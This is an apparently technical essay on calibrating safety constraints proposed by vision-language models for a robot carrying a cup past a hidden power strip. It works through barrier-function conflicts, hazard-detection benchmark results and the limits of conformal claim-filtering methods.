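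Contradictions can arise when the VLM proposes a constraint late. Suppose the laptop and the power strip are 30 cm apart and the cup is halfway between them when the robot learns that it must keep the cup 20 cm away from each. Both barrier functions equal −5 cm. With α(h) equal to h per second, the laptop constraint requires the cup to move toward the strip at 5 cm per second or faster, and the strip constraint requires the same speed toward the laptop, so no command satisfies both. The designer has to decide beforehand what the filter should do in such a case, for example relax the less serious constraint.

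Needless constraints can also cause harm when the list is incomplete. On this desk, a constraint that keeps the cup away from the lamp makes the prediction set look more cautious, but when the filter enforces it, the robot may take a worse path over the papers that hide the power strip.

Even a complete list of constraints protects the robot only if the filter has an accurate enough estimate of where the robot is. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) uses conformal prediction to calibrate a bound on the error in the robot's estimated state, and builds that bound into the filter's safety condition. This gives a probabilistic guarantee over a limited period, which the paper illustrates with obstacle avoidance. If a team combined such a bound with a calibrated list of constraints, the chance of at least one failing could be as high as the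 sum of their error rates. For example, with a 10% chance of an incomplete list and a 5% chance of a state error outside the bound, at least one would fail in up to 15% of cases.

If the prediction set includes "another constraint is needed", the filter should still enforce the listed constraints, and the robot has to do something more:

- It can slow down, which reduces spills and gives the camera more time to find the strip. The cup may still pass over it.
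- It can ask, which helps if the person knows about the strip.
- It can stop, which protects the strip but leaves the task unfinished.

A sensible order would be to slow down and look again, then ask, then stop. But a second image produces a second candidate list, so the team would have to run the same two-stage procedure on every calibration scene.

The robot could not avoid these interruptions. If the list is complete in 85.7% of scenes and the target is 90%, the set must include the residual option in at least 4.3% of scenes. That minimum assumes the option appears only where it is needed and the threshold never removes a required constraint. With a realistic VLM, the robot would be interrupted considerably more often.

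### When two constraints count as the same

All of these numbers depend on deciding which candidates match the required constraints. For a safety filter, the natural test is whether two constraints forbid the same motions. "Keep clear of the power strip" and "do not carry the cup above the extension lead" share few words, but they are equivalent if the software builds the same forbidden region from both. A constraint on an object that the detector cannot locate forbids nothing, so under this test it counts as an omission.

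Let F(c) be the set of motions that constraint c forbids. A candidate should count as a match if it forbids everything the required constraint forbids, even if it also forbids other motions. Suppose the robot must not cross a power strip on the right side of a desk. "Stay off the right half of the desk" should count, although it leaves the robot less workspace. "Move slowly over the power strip" should not count, because it still allows slow crossings.

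Partial overlap is harder to handle. "Keep clear of the papers" might cover most of the strip but leave out the end where the plugs are. The simplest policy is to treat this as an omission, like any other doubtful match. A team could instead use the uncovered share of F as a loss in conformal risk control. That would penalize near misses less than complete omissions, but the loss would measure area rather than risk, and the uncovered end of the strip may be where water would do the most damage.

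Several candidates may also cover a required constraint together when none of them does so alone. The buffer around the laptop might include the end of the strip that the papers leave exposed. To allow for this, the score of a required constraint r can be

s(r) = the smallest q for which F(r) lies inside the union of all F(c) with s(c) ≤ q.

Raising q only adds constraints, so once the set covers r, it still covers r at every higher threshold. The calibration therefore works as before.

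A team could approximate this test in simulation by enforcing only the candidates, running many trips across the desk and checking whether any trip violates the expert's constraint. If none of 300 random trips does, the violation rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This is weaker than a proof that F(r) is covered, and it applies only to trips like the simulated ones. The expert also has to do more work, marking a region or a limit for each hazard instead of writing a sentence.

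### How many hazards a VLM finds

The calculations above assumed that the VLM proposes each required constraint in 95% of scenes. The best recent evidence on finding hazards suggests this rate may be very optimistic.

Yao, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *HomeSafeBench*, placed VLMs in simulated homes and had them look for hazards. Each of the 1,000 tasks contained between one and five hazards of five kinds: fire, electric shock, falling objects, tripping, and dangers to children. The model saw the home through a first-person camera and had up to 20 steps in which to walk, turn, look up or down, and report what it found. A report counted as correct only if it had both the right kind of hazard and the right objects, as judged by GPT-5.5. (A looser matching rule, which checks only the kind of hazard, is more likely to overestimate performance.) Recall is the share of hazards that the model found,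 and precision is the share of its reports that were correct:

| Inspector | Recall | Precision | Recall, electrical hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (50 of the tasks) | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31% | 30% | 29% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 30% | 41% | 19% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 19% | 46% | 11% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 18% | 59% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 14% | 36% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 12% | 47% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained for the task | 37% | 58% | 28% |

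Yao and colleagues conclude that the models report too few hazards, which is true of most of them but not of GPT-5.5. Its recall and precision are nearly equal, so it made about as many reports as there were hazards, but most of those reports were wrong.

If GPT-5.5 had a 31% chance of finding each hazard, independently of the others, it would find all three hazards in a three-hazard home 3% of the time. About 9% of its lists would be complete over the whole benchmark. No threshold could then come close to 90% coverage under the "all of them" criterion without a residual option.

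These figures don't measure how often a model omits robot constraints. A banana on the floor is a hazard for people but may be irrelevant to a robot arm, while a power strip becomes more dangerous when the robot is carrying water. IS-Bench, another household benchmark, is closer in this respect, since Yao and colleagues describe it as testing whether agents avoid or reduce risks while carrying out everyday tasks.

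Low recall can also mean that the model never looked in the right place. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot and walked very little. To test the effect of exploration, Yao and colleagues restricted some models to reporting from a single view. GPT-5.5's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 30.8 to 23.0. The specially trained model fell from 45.3 to 24.8, so most of its advantage came from exploring better. The single-view scores are more relevant to a camera fixed above a desk, but they understate how well a model recognises what it can see, because some hazards were out of view.

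In another respect, the benchmark was easier than a real home because the team kept only the 19% of possible hazards that GPT-5.5 had rated as both clearly visible and convincing. A power strip under a pile of papers would probably have been excluded.

*TSHA* (2026) covers more kinds of danger, with 64 types of indoor hazard, and also finds substantial weaknesses across 22 VLMs.

Models do much better when someone has already described the danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark based on hospital injury reports. In one part, the model reads a short description of a scene, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and chooses the most likely injury from four options. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% over 319 scenes. When the models had to recognise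 the risk from a video, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5.

The models and tasks differ from those in HomeSafeBench, so the gap between 92% and 31% can't be interpreted precisely, but it is consistent with the higher recall that Brunke and colleagues achieved by asking about one object and one relation at a time. Recall seems to depend heavily on how much the prompt narrows the search. A high score on questions about named hazards is therefore poor evidence that a VLM will write a complete list.

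ASIMOV-2.0 also shows why a separate filter should enforce the constraints. In a test with 164 images, Jindal and colleagues stated a physical limit in the prompt, such as the maximum weight the robot could lift, and asked the model to point to objects that satisfied it. The models violated the constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases. A filter that enforces a barrier function would keep applying the rule, but a model would still have to decide which objects the rule applies to.

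### Removing false statements

A conformal method for VLM output already exists, and it might look like a ready-made solution for constraints. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, developed ConfLVLM to remove false statements from descriptions of images. It works as follows:

1. The VLM describes an image.
2. The software splits the description into separate claims.
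3. A scoring function rates how well each claim fits the image.
4. The software deletes claims whose score is at or below a threshold and merges the rest into a new description.

Each description has a loss that grows with the number and seriousness of its errors. In tests on everyday photographs, an invented object added 3 to the loss and any other error added 1. For each calibration image, the team finds the lowest threshold at which the remaining claims have a loss of at most λ. The conformal threshold is the usual quantile of these per-image thresholds, and the loss for a new image is then at most λ with probability at least 1 − α.

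An empty description has a loss of zero, so ConfLVLM can always meet its target by deleting everything. Li, Yan and colleagues say they leave aside "omission of information". In the desk example, ConfLVLM could remove a false claim about the lamp but could not add the missing power strip. Its guarantee would still hold if it also removed the laptop from the description.

In the experiments, ConfLVLM removed many true claims along with the false ones. LLaVA-1.5 made an error in 87.8% of its descriptions. (The abstract presents this as a rate per claim, but the results count whole descriptions.) With λ = 0 and α = 10%, ConfLVLM removed 95% of LLaVA's false claims and 85% of those made by GPT-4o-mini, a more accurate model. The F1 scores in the same table imply that only about one in three of the claims removed from LLaVA's descriptions was false, and about one in 19 for GPT-4o-mini.

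Deleting claims at random gave almost the same proportions, so the threshold must have removed roughly 85% of GPT-4o-mini's claims, whether true or false. Deleting constraints at this rate would be dangerous because most of the deleted constraints would be correct.

Newer methods may delete fewer claims. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) uses signals from the VLM, including its estimate of whether each claim is true, and reports far fewer cases in which every claim is deleted. But its guarantee also concerns the accuracy of claims, so an incomplete list can still satisfy it.

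A single threshold would not reliably control both kinds of error either. Lowering the minimum confidence keeps more required constraints but also more needless ones. If a scene has a required constraint with a confidence of 0.3 and a needless one with 0.5, any threshold that keeps the required constraint also keeps the needless one.

ConfLVLM's guarantee would suit permissions better than prohibitions. In a system like CORE, where the robot may enter only areas declared safe, a missing permission reduces the space it can use, while a false one can lead to an accident, so deleting doubtful permissions is the cautious choice. If the expert marks "the desk surface is safe" as false whenever a power strip lies under the papers, an overlooked strip appears in the calibration data as a false statement, which a threshold can remove, rather than a missing one.

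Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would not let the VLM see what is under paper, so a strict threshold would also rule out harmless desks that look the same. Deleting a permission for a small area ("the empty strip of desk along the front edge") would take less room from the robot than deleting a single permission for the whole desk. But if a threshold deleted permissions as often as ConfLVLM deleted GPT-4o-mini's claims, the robot would seldom have anywhere to carry the cup.
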